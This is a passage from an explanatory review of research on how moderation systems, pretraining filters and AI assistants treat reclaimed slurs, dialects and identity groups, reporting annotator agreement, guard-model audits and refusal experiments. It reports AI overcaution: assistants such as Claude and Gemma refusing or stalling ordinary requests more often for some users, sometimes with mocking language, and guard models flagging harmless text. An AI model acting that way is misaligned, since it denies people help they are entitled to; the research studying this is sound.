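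Dorn and colleagues tested how systems treat slurs in writing by gender-queer people, a term that includes trans and non-binary people. They made 109 templates from tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then filled each template with eight different slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group and if written by an outsider. The annotators considered 15.5% of the texts harmful from a member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

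The instructions created part of that gap, because they defined most kinds of attack as harmful only when they came from an outsider. But the three language models in the study (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and a Mistral model) were given the same definition and still flagged many harmless texts by group members. The toxicity classifiers Perspective and Detoxify also flagged many such texts.

All five systems did worst on 464 texts that clearly came from a member of the group, for instance because the writer said "us". Dorn and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the system flags. F1 is 1 if both shares are 100% and low if either is low. The best F1 on these texts was 0.24.

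That number makes the systems look somewhat worse than they were. The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, and when harm is so rare, even a good system can raise more false alarms than true ones. But the figures also imply that GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary tweets, since Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify rated as highly toxic.

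The systems also relied heavily on which slur a text contained. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when they had no information about the author, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

### Do members of a community agree with each other?

Dorn and colleagues' annotators gave the same answer about 77% of the time, which suggests that a community has a shared view that a system could learn. Chance and colleagues found much less agreement in a study published in April 2026.

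The researchers collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word ("bitch") and the f-word (the slur for gay men). They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work on AI. Twenty-one people completed the task, each for a slur that targets a community they belong to, and seven of them also gave interviews. The annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

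Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is how often annotators disagree, and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all their answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers consider 0.8 high. Suppose half of all answers are "yes", so two shuffled answers differ 50% of the time. If annotators judging the same post differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2.

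Alpha averaged 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word across all seven questions. The table gives the results for four of them. Its last two rows show the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between Perspective's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who would report the post.

| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the slur is reclaimed | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
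| Agreement on whether it is derogatory | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on reporting a group member's post | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting an outsider's post | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Perspective's distance from annotators, group member's post | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Perspective's distance from annotators, outsider's post | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. One annotator took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" to refer to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, or the b-word for a dog. Annotators saw only the text. Seeing the author's profile or the rest of the conversation might have settled many of these cases.

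Other disagreements were about which uses of the words should be allowed, and more context wouldn't settle those. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to gay men who aren't trans. Another interviewee wondered how to weigh the harm a post does to some community members against the harm that removing it does to others.

Alpha can also understate agreement. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post, a few scattered exceptions are enough to bring alpha close to zero. This may explain the alpha of −0.06 for outsiders' use of the n-word, since both people interviewed about that word thought only Black people should use it.

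Dorn and colleagues also recruited through Queer in AI, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain the contrast with Chance and colleagues. Dorn and colleagues' annotators applied a detailed written definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked people what they themselves would want. Dorn and colleagues also discarded 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and another harmless. A written rule can therefore lead people to agree on how to apply it even if they might disagree about whether it is a good rule.

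Agreement also varied in a much larger study, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026), in which 165 native speakers labelled 4,983 posts for a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Authors' profiles were available for the Italian and Spanish posts but not for the English ones. The profiles may have helped annotators agree, but the posts came from different collections, so agreement may have differed between languages for other reasons. These annotators also included people outside the LGBTQ+ community.

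So there may be no single community judgement for a system to match. If six Black annotators split three to three over a post, either deleting it or leaving it up overrules half of them. Fisher and Howard's appeal to a reasonable audience has the same problem, because reasonable members of the community disagree here. Under their rule, the act would then count as unclear, and the decision would turn on the post's likely harms and benefits.

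Disagreement between annotators doesn't excuse every error, though. In one post, the writer proudly called herself a big Black bitch. Perspective's score for it was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if a group member had written it. Perspective also never scored a post containing the n-word below 0.40. Its scores aren't vote shares, so a gap between a score and the annotators' share doesn't by itself prove an error. But for the n-word, its scores were three times as far from the annotators' view of Black authors as from their view of outsiders, so Perspective in effect scored everyone who used the word as an outsider.

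### Eight newer systems against a majority vote

Chance and Chang later used the same 300 posts to test eight systems that might replace Perspective. Four were built for moderation: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. The other four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Chance and Chang labelled a post as reclaimed if most annotators saw pride or insular reclamation in it, and as derogatory otherwise. About 59% of the posts were labelled reclaimed.

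They compared the systems with these labels using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A system that marked every post as reclaimed would agree with the annotators on 59% of posts, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 59%. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04.

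WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. A platform that acted on those flags would treat each affirmation as an attack, much as in what Kukla calls discursive injustice. But WildGuard's developers built it mainly to judge requests to an assistant, and Chance and Chang tested it on posts instead. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on a social network, but it is little evidence of how well WildGuard judges requests.

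The results for Llama Guard 3 have a related problem, because Chance and Chang counted its "unsafe" verdicts as "derogatory", which is a different judgement. This probably matters less here, since the category it gave was almost always hate. Llama Guard's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people, yet the model often flagged posts in which the annotators saw the n-word or f-word as reclaimed.

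The labels are a more serious problem. Annotators chose "neither" when a slur wasn't reclaimed, and Chance and Chang treated that answer as "derogatory". A post that used the British word for cigarettes would therefore count as derogatory, and a system that recognized it as harmless would lose a point. Annotators also had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the general-purpose models didn't mention this.

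Annotators agreed on whether the n-word was reclaimed no more than chance would predict. Their majority vote is therefore an unreliable standard, and even an excellent system might do poorly against it. The slurs also rank in the same order by annotator agreement and by system performance, with the b-word highest and the n-word lowest on both. Chance and Chang suggest that current systems understand Black users' language least well, but accept that they can't establish the cause. They may be right, and Perspective's scores for the n-word fit that explanation, but the low kappas alone are weak evidence for it.

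The sample is also small, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Of those 300 posts, 141 came from DynaHate, a collection made up largely of sentences people wrote to fool a hate speech detector. These sentences had no real audience, so the writer's purpose in using a slur is partly fictional. The language models date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and Song's results suggest that newer models handle clear sentences far better, but nobody has shown that they also do better on these posts.

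### What adding a definition changed

If a model misjudges reclaimed slurs because its policy doesn't mention them, an operator could try explaining them in the policy. Chance and Chang tried this by adding a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system.

Most of this gain came from lower scores for reclaimed and derogatory posts alike. The probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed posts is only weak evidence of better judgement, because it wasn't consistent across slurs. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, derogatory posts had the larger drop (0.05, against 0.02 for reclaimed ones). ShieldGemma counts a post as a violation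 if it scores above 0.5, so a drop of 0.13 clears any post that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63, whether reclaimed or derogatory. Raising the threshold would have had much the same effect.

F1 can rise even when a system gets no better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 59 reclaimed posts and 41 derogatory ones, and a system treats any unflagged post as reclaimed.

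| Invented example | Reclaimed posts cleared (of 59) | Derogatory posts cleared (of 41) | F1 for reclaimed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 (34%) | 10 (24%) | 0.45 |
| After the change | 40 (68%) | 26 (63%) | 0.64 |
| Flagging nothing | 59 (100%) | 41 (100%) | 0.74 |

After the change, the system clears twice as many reclaimed posts, but it is worse at distinguishing them from derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's score of 0.64 is lower than a platform could get on these posts by turning moderation off. With the added sentence, more of the targeted groups' own posts stay up, but so do more posts that attack them.

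Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed more with the annotators when the prompt included definitions, while Llama 3.1 did worse. For all three slurs, the definitions corrected more of Gemma 2's labels than they made wrong. The models' explanations also used the prompt's vocabulary, whichever label they gave. For example, "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in their explanations of why a post was derogatory. An explanation that repeats the policy's terms is therefore poor evidence that the model applied them.

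The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, so the improvement for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 may have come from that assumption rather than from the definitions.

### Would it help to know who is speaking?

The writer's identity matters to human judges. Dorn and colleagues' annotators called five times as many texts harmful when they imagined an outsider had written them as when they imagined a group member had, although the definition of harm encouraged this. Telling language models that a group member had written a text helped only slightly. GPT-3.5's F1 on those texts rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, and Llama 2's barely changed. Four worked examples with explanations helped more, bringing GPT-3.5 to 0.47 and Llama 2 to 0.53, but Mistral's score fell. Models of that generation seem to have needed examples of how group membership affects whether a text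 is harmful, and even with them they flagged many harmless texts.

A platform usually doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it would have to guess or ask. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried guessing for the competition that Ferrando and colleagues ran. They had a language model judge from each tweet and profile whether the author seemed affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second model on those guesses and combined it with a detector of reclaimed slurs. The combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler one, and the differences could be due to chance. The simpler system could also read the profiles, so the experiment shows only that an explicit guess about identity added nothing to them, not that profiles are useless.

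Many profiles don't show the signs of group membership that such a system relies on. One Spanish tweet in the data used a reclaimed slur cheerfully, but its author's profile listed only a profession, architect, and a city in Colombia. A detector that relied on these signs would serve openly gay users better than closeted ones, who may risk the most by adding them.

Guessing which users are gay also creates a record that could hurt them if their families, employers or governments saw it, even when the guess is wrong. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and misclassification, and state in their project notes that nobody should use the model to infer or expose a person's LGBTQ+ identity. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation because it supports surveillance.

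Asking users to declare their identity would avoid guessing it secretly, but if a rainbow flag in a profile let its owner use slurs, people who wanted to abuse gay users would add one to impersonate them. A platform could demand proof, but then it would hold an even more dangerous record. Honest declarations wouldn't solve the problem either, because the annotators judged some group members' posts harmful, especially when the writer aimed the slur at someone else.

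Chance and Chang would instead send posts whose meaning depends on context to human reviewers and involve communities in writing the policies. A reviewer can look at the conversation and see that two people are friends without recording either one's sexuality. This would cost more than automation, and a reviewer from the community would still have to decide cases its members disagree about. Some platforms let each user choose what to filter, which avoids imposing one answer on everybody. But a participant in an earlier study of these controls objected to a single switch for the n-word because it would also hide the word when Black users reclaim it.

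## Audits of filters and moderation services on real text

Röttger and colleagues wrote the sentences in HateCheck themselves, and Dorn and colleagues put slurs into templates. Other researchers have audited filters on text that people published for their own reasons. These audits show how a filter handles the news, gossip, advertising and pornography it processes in practice, and how much text it removes. But researchers can't control what else the text says, as they can when they swap identity terms in a test sentence. Web pages about transgender people differ in many ways from pages about cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). If a filter flags pages about one group more often, the cause could be the group's name or anything that tends to appear alongside it.

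### Seven systems on sentences from the web

Stranisci and colleagues ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin. The sentences came from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The four filters are the list of sexual vocabulary, a list of slurs, a classifier used to prepare the Dolma training dataset, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention each group.

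| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Sexual-vocabulary list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

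The sexual-vocabulary list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because its slurs mostly target other groups.

Stranisci and colleagues use the term "epistemic erasure" for a pattern in which filters disproportionately remove mentions of marginalized groups before training, and guard models suppress such mentions again once the model is in use. The figures don't fully support their claim that all the systems over-flag marginalized groups. HateBERT flagged almost nothing, and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Llama Guard and MD-Judge also flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

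### Do these figures show erasure?

The rates come from a set that Stranisci and colleagues describe as 72,659 sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, so they don't show how often a filter flags a group's sentences in general. Suppose a word list flags 50 out of 1,000 web sentences about each of two groups, and other filters flag another 50 about Group A but only 10 about Group B. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate would be 50% for Group A (50 of 100) and 83% for Group B (50 of 60), even though the list flagged both groups equally often and the filters together flagged fewer sentences about Group B.

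The same selection affects the guard models' flag rates. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model marked only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe, so the much higher rates in the table are not typical of web text. Two of the guard models agreed fairly well with the sexual-vocabulary list (a kappa of about 0.5). If more of the transgender sentences entered the set because of a sexual word, the guard models would flag more of them even if gender had no effect on their output.

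The published numbers also don't quite fit the description of the set. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so it is unclear which sentences the rates describe.

The audit's most extreme result was for sentences mentioning Central America. The sexual-vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. If nearly all of these sentences contain a sexual term, most of them probably come from a narrow range of pages, such as pornography or escort advertising, and the high rates probably have little to do with Central Americans themselves. Removing those pages would remove mentions of Central Americans from the training data, but it might also keep a model from learning to associate them with sex.

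Two linguistics students judged whether the systems' flags were justified. For each of 500 sentences, they decided whether they would remove the document, and could note any harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The Dolma classifier had flagged one sentence they kept, which explained how doctors examine warts. An annotator worried that removing it would deprive people with the condition of useful information.

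Those percentages are probably too high for flagged text as a whole, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Text that every system flags is more likely to deserve removal. The students were also lenient by some standards. They would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, since removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but would have removed a similar one for webcam performers because it objectified them. All three guard models flagged both advertisements, and a developer who wants neither in the training data isn't obviously wrong.

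The two students agreed on 85% of their answers, a kappa of 0.46. Chance and colleagues found much disagreement among community members about reclaimed slurs, so two students can't settle what a whole community would keep. The percentages suggest that the systems flag a lot of text that careful readers would keep. Because they combine all groups, they don't show that the systems make this mistake more often with text about trans people or women.

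### What one word list removed

An earlier audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), avoided the selection problem by comparing a dataset before and after filtering. The dataset, C4, was built from Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5. Its makers had removed every page containing any word on a blocklist, the same list that Stranisci and colleagues later tested as the sexual-vocabulary filter. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. It includes "sex", the slur for gay men and the form of the n-word ending in "-a".

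The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, which held 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that remained. A rule that rejects a page for a single blocked word is more likely to reject long pages, since they have more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to be filtered out. In a manual check of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages in that check were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, but it also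 removed a considerable amount of ordinary writing about gay people.

The blocklist's removal rates differed most by dialect. It removed 42% of pages that a program classified as African American English, 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. These are shares of all the pages that reached the blocklist, so they don't have the selection problem that affects the later audit. However, they depend on the same dialect program that Sap and colleagues used on tweets, and the program works much less well on web pages.

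### How much African American English is left

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran that program on 12 public training datasets. It classified 0.07% of the pages in C4 as AAE, compared with 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.18% in RedPajama's lightly filtered successor, the highest share of the 12. These shares are tiny compared with the Black share of the American population, even though not all Black Americans use AAE.

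The blocklist accounts for only part of the shortage. Deas and colleagues found that AAE would have made up just 0.11% of C4 even without it. The web pages that developers collect contain little AAE to begin with, and C4's earlier filters may have removed some of it too. One of those filters kept only pages that a language detector was at least 99% sure were in English.

Three native speakers of African American English (AAE), all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the program had classified as AAE. They found features of AAE in fewer than half. The share fell as the program's estimated probability of AAE rose, from 44.7% of texts with an estimate between 50% and 60% to 23% of those with an estimate above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

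This weakens the 42% figure, because many of the pages behind it may have been lists that few readers would miss. It also complicates another of Deas and colleagues' findings, that 13 of 16 automated filters gave AAE web texts lower scores than texts in white-aligned English. They selected AAE texts that the program rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, but in C4 fewer than a third of such texts contained any. Some of the filters may therefore have given low scores to lists of search terms rather than to AAE. When Deas and colleagues used transcripts of conversations between AAE speakers instead, most filters scored them higher than AAE tweets and song lyrics, but that experiment had no white-aligned texts for comparison.

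The AAE that remains in C4 is also of poor quality. The annotators thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts in which they found features of AAE. Most of those texts looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". The blocklist wasn't purely harmful, because it also removed many texts that the annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped, though they rarely agreed on which texts those were.

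Word lists are only one way to filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical papers on language models and their training data and sorted the filters for harmful content into eight types. Results for one blocklist and one dataset from 2019 therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, especially where companies don't publish their data.

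### Whose stories a moderation service blocks

Companies that sell moderation services don't reveal how the services work, but anyone can submit text and record the results. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* with five systems: Perspective, Llama Guard, Google's and OpenAI's services, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They submitted about 544,000 online comments and similar short texts, and 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

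For systems that return a yes-or-no verdict, they measured the suppression of speech about a group *i* as a ratio:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{false positive rate for texts about group } i}{\text{false positive rate for all texts}}$$

A ratio of 1 means a system wrongly flags texts about the group as often as texts in general. On the longer texts, Claude wrongly flagged about 8% overall but 25% of those about men, a ratio of about 3. For systems that return scores, Proebsting and colleagues compared typical scores in the same way.

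Men also had the highest ratio for OpenAI's verdicts on the longer texts, at 5.05. On the short texts, Llama Guard and Claude had their highest ratios for white people. Across the study, nearly every group, dominant or marginalized, had more false positives than average. The main exceptions were Christians and straight people.

A ratio above 1 may therefore reflect what the texts are about rather than a bias against marginalized groups. When Proebsting and colleagues read samples of the wrongly flagged longer texts, violence was the most common theme for four of the five systems, and films about men may contain more shootings. On the short texts, marginalized groups did fare worse than the corresponding dominant groups, except for race. The most consistent problem was with texts about religions other than Christianity, which every system treated more harshly even after a statistical adjustment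 for length, the other groups mentioned and the presence of slurs.

Systems tended to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about sexual orientation for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the texts may explain some of this. In template sentences, which remove those differences, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost nothing about most groups, but its ratio was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. Its developers had trained it on similar templates, which seems to have solved the problem for most identity terms but not for words about sexuality.

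These texts are about the groups and not necessarily by them. Film summaries also differ from user requests, so testing whether assistants refuse some people more often than others requires separate experiments. But if a company puts one of these services between a model and its users, the service may block stories about Muslim families more often than stories about Christian ones.

### Services that flag too much and too little

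Proebsting and colleagues looked only at harmless texts, so a service that flagged nothing would have made no errors. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often five services flagged harmless texts and how often they missed hateful ones, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives results for three of its four datasets. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless texts flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts missed.

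| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (often implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Google's service behaved as if its threshold were very low. On a fourth dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. No single threshold would fix both of the errors made by OpenAI's service, which flagged 41% of the harmless short posts in HateXplain but missed 53% of the hate in SBIC, where hate often takes the form of stereotypes and hints.

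Perspective's good results on Civil Comments call for some caution because Jigsaw published both the dataset and the tool. Perspective did much worse on the other datasets, so a news site that relied on Jigsaw's own test scores would have expected too much of it.

Hartmann and colleagues masked words in misclassified texts and recorded how the scores changed, to find out which words led to errors. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised the hate scores of harmless texts, while words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. Because this test covered only texts the services got wrong, it doesn't show how often the same words appeared without causing errors. But swapping identity terms within sentences gave a similar result, with terms for LGBTQ people raising scores in every service.

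This reliance on names seems to expose LGBTQ people to both kinds of error. Services over-flagged texts that mentioned them but often missed hints and coded insults against them. This is stronger evidence that the two errors share a cause than Sabadin and colleagues found by comparing languages, though it doesn't apply to every group. Terms for Asian and Latino people raised scores little or not at all, and the services tended to miss hate against them, so these groups mainly lacked protection.

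Hartmann and colleagues also sorted a sample of about 2,000 errors by hand. Replies that opposed hate made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Depending on the service, they thought that 2% to 13% of the false positives were in fact hateful and that 7% to 12% of the false negatives weren't, so the service had classified those texts correctly.

The choice of service therefore matters a great deal to the people whose posts it moderates. Fasching and Lelkes reached a similar conclusion using constructed sentences, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication. Seven systems often gave different results for the same sentence, and the results varied more for groups defined by education, interests or class than for those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Companies have changed their services since 2024, but a newer or more specialized product isn't necessarily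 safer. In Chance and Chang's tests on reclaimed slurs, whether a system was built for moderation explained little of the difference in performance.

### How a filter could affect people it never judges

A moderation service judges a particular person's words, and that person may notice. A pretraining filter can affect someone who has never written anything online. Suppose a woman who speaks AAE asks an assistant to explain a letter about her benefits. A filter could affect the answer through a chain of four steps:

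1. The filter removes a larger share of pages in AAE than of other pages.
2. The training data therefore contains less AAE.
3. The model learns to understand AAE less well.
4. The assistant misreads her question or gives her a worse answer.

She could also be affected when someone else asks the model what people like her think or need, because its answer will depend more on what outsiders have written about them.

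Researchers have measured the first two steps, although errors in the dialect program make the size of both uncertain. The evidence for the third step is weaker. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance on text from and about minorities a direct consequence of the filtering, but they didn't train any models to check. In their closest test, they had a model built on T5 answer 294,000 questions, each requiring a choice between people of two ethnicities. The model favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people, and the words around "Jewish" in C4 were also more positive than those around "Arab". That suggests a model can learn biases from its training data, but Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown that one caused the other. The test also concerned text that stayed in the data, not text that a filter removed.

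Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Albert Xu and others as evidence that similar filtering can make a model worse for the affected community. They also cite work showing that filtering toxic text makes models less likely to produce unsafe output but also lowers their general performance. None of these audits measured the fourth step, whether users from the affected groups get worse answers.

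Testing the third step would be fairly simple but expensive. Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without the blocklist, so a developer could train the same model on each version and compare how well the two process AAE or answer questions about gay relationships. The difference might be small because neither version contains much AAE.

Even if every step held, most theories of silencing wouldn't cover the people whose pages the filter removed from the training data, since their intended readers can still find and understand those pages. The closest match is Fricker's hermeneutical injustice, in which a group has too little say in shaping shared concepts. If people increasingly learn about the world from language models, leaving a group out of the training data could become a way of excluding it from shaping those concepts.

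Adding more training text wouldn't necessarily fix it. A model trained on more advertisements that imitate AAE might learn a caricature of AAE speakers, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting real conversations without the speakers' consent would threaten their privacy.

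## Experiments on whom assistants refuse

An assistant can also fail people directly by refusing their requests. Researchers test for this by sending a model many versions of the same request that differ in one detail, usually the name of a group.

The effect of a refusal depends on where the group's name appears in the request. An assistant that refuses to explain fractions more often when the user says she is Muslim treats its users unequally. If it refuses anyone who asks how Ramadan began, it keeps harmless information from all its users, though Muslims may be the most likely to ask. If it refuses to write insults about Muslims more often than insults about Taoists, it protects Muslims, and the users it turns away had no fair claim to its help. A high rate of refusing to write abuse about a group doesn't silence that group, though papers often call all of these differences bias.

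### Users who state their identity

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of invented users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3, and counted it as a refusal whenever a model chose no answer.

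Claude refused almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as having little education and not being a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, refused these users 0.03% and 1.83% of the time, both slightly less often than without a biography.

The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, including imitations of broken English. In one refusal, Claude declined because the terminology seemed outside the user's life experience in a small village, although it could answer the same question for other users. This resembles Spewak's *Frankenstein* case, in which a teacher sets aside a student's suggestion because he assumes she couldn't discuss it usefully.

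Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. Also, few people introduce themselves before asking a quiz question. The conference paper came out in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they signal it through dialect. They collected over 24,000 responses from two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. Each prompt contained the opening words of a Wikipedia sentence about gender, race, religion or politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in standard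 English, African American English (AAE) or Singapore English.

Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma refused each version of 2,201 prompts and how many of those refusals were hard, meaning that Gemma refused openly.

| Version of the prompt | All refusals | Rate | Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Says he is white | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
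| AAE instruction | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Standard English, no identity | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singapore English instruction | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimate that a user was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be refused if he said he was Black than if he said he was white. Gemma refused 706 of the prompts in some versions but not in others, so the subject of the prompt can't fully explain the refusals. Some of those 706 could be due to chance, because the researchers collected only one response to each version and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. But the overall gap between the Black and white users is much too large to be due to chance.

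The gap was even larger between users who described themselves and users who didn't. The white sales executive was refused 16 percentage points more often than a user who gave no identity, about twice the raw gap between the Black and white users. Every self-description also included a sex and a job, so the experiment can't show how much of that increase came from mentioning race.

### Is a request for the "full prompt" a refusal?

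Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were hard refusals. Haq and Saldías count the rest as soft refusals, in which Gemma avoided the task less directly, often by asking the user for the "full prompt" or the rest of their thought. They argue that if the prompts had really needed clarification, Gemma would have asked every user for it equally often, because the prompts were the same for everyone.

This is a good argument that the self-descriptions affected Gemma's responses, but a weaker one for their explanation that naming a group sets off safety filters. The prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and a human assistant might reasonably ask for the rest. Gemma may have become more conversational when a user introduced himself. In one response to the Black user, it completed the task and then wished him luck with his sales work. Being more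 conversational would probably lead it to ask more questions, but wouldn't explain why it asked the Black user more questions than the white user. If safety filters were responsible, one might also expect Gemma to give the Black user more hard refusals, but it gave the white user more (15 against 7, both small numbers).

A needless question is a much smaller failure than a blocked request, because the user can answer it and carry on. It becomes more serious if the same person gets one every day or gives up. Haq and Saldías put the self-descriptions in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's message. Many assistants store facts about their users between conversations, so a user who once mentioned being Black could get more of these questions for months without knowing why.

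The dialect results are weaker evidence about real speakers. Haq and Saldías drafted the AAE and Singapore English instructions with a language model's help instead of asking speakers to write them. They checked the instructions against linguists' descriptions and left the Wikipedia text in standard English. They acknowledge that the results show how a model reacts to a few marked features, not how it treats people who speak these varieties.

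Haq and Saldías also describe dialect as a way past safety filters, but this relies on comparing the dialect prompts with prompts that stated the user's identity. Compared with standard English prompts that stated no identity, the refusal rate was clearly lower only for Singapore English, and it was slightly higher for AAE.

### Personas and jokes

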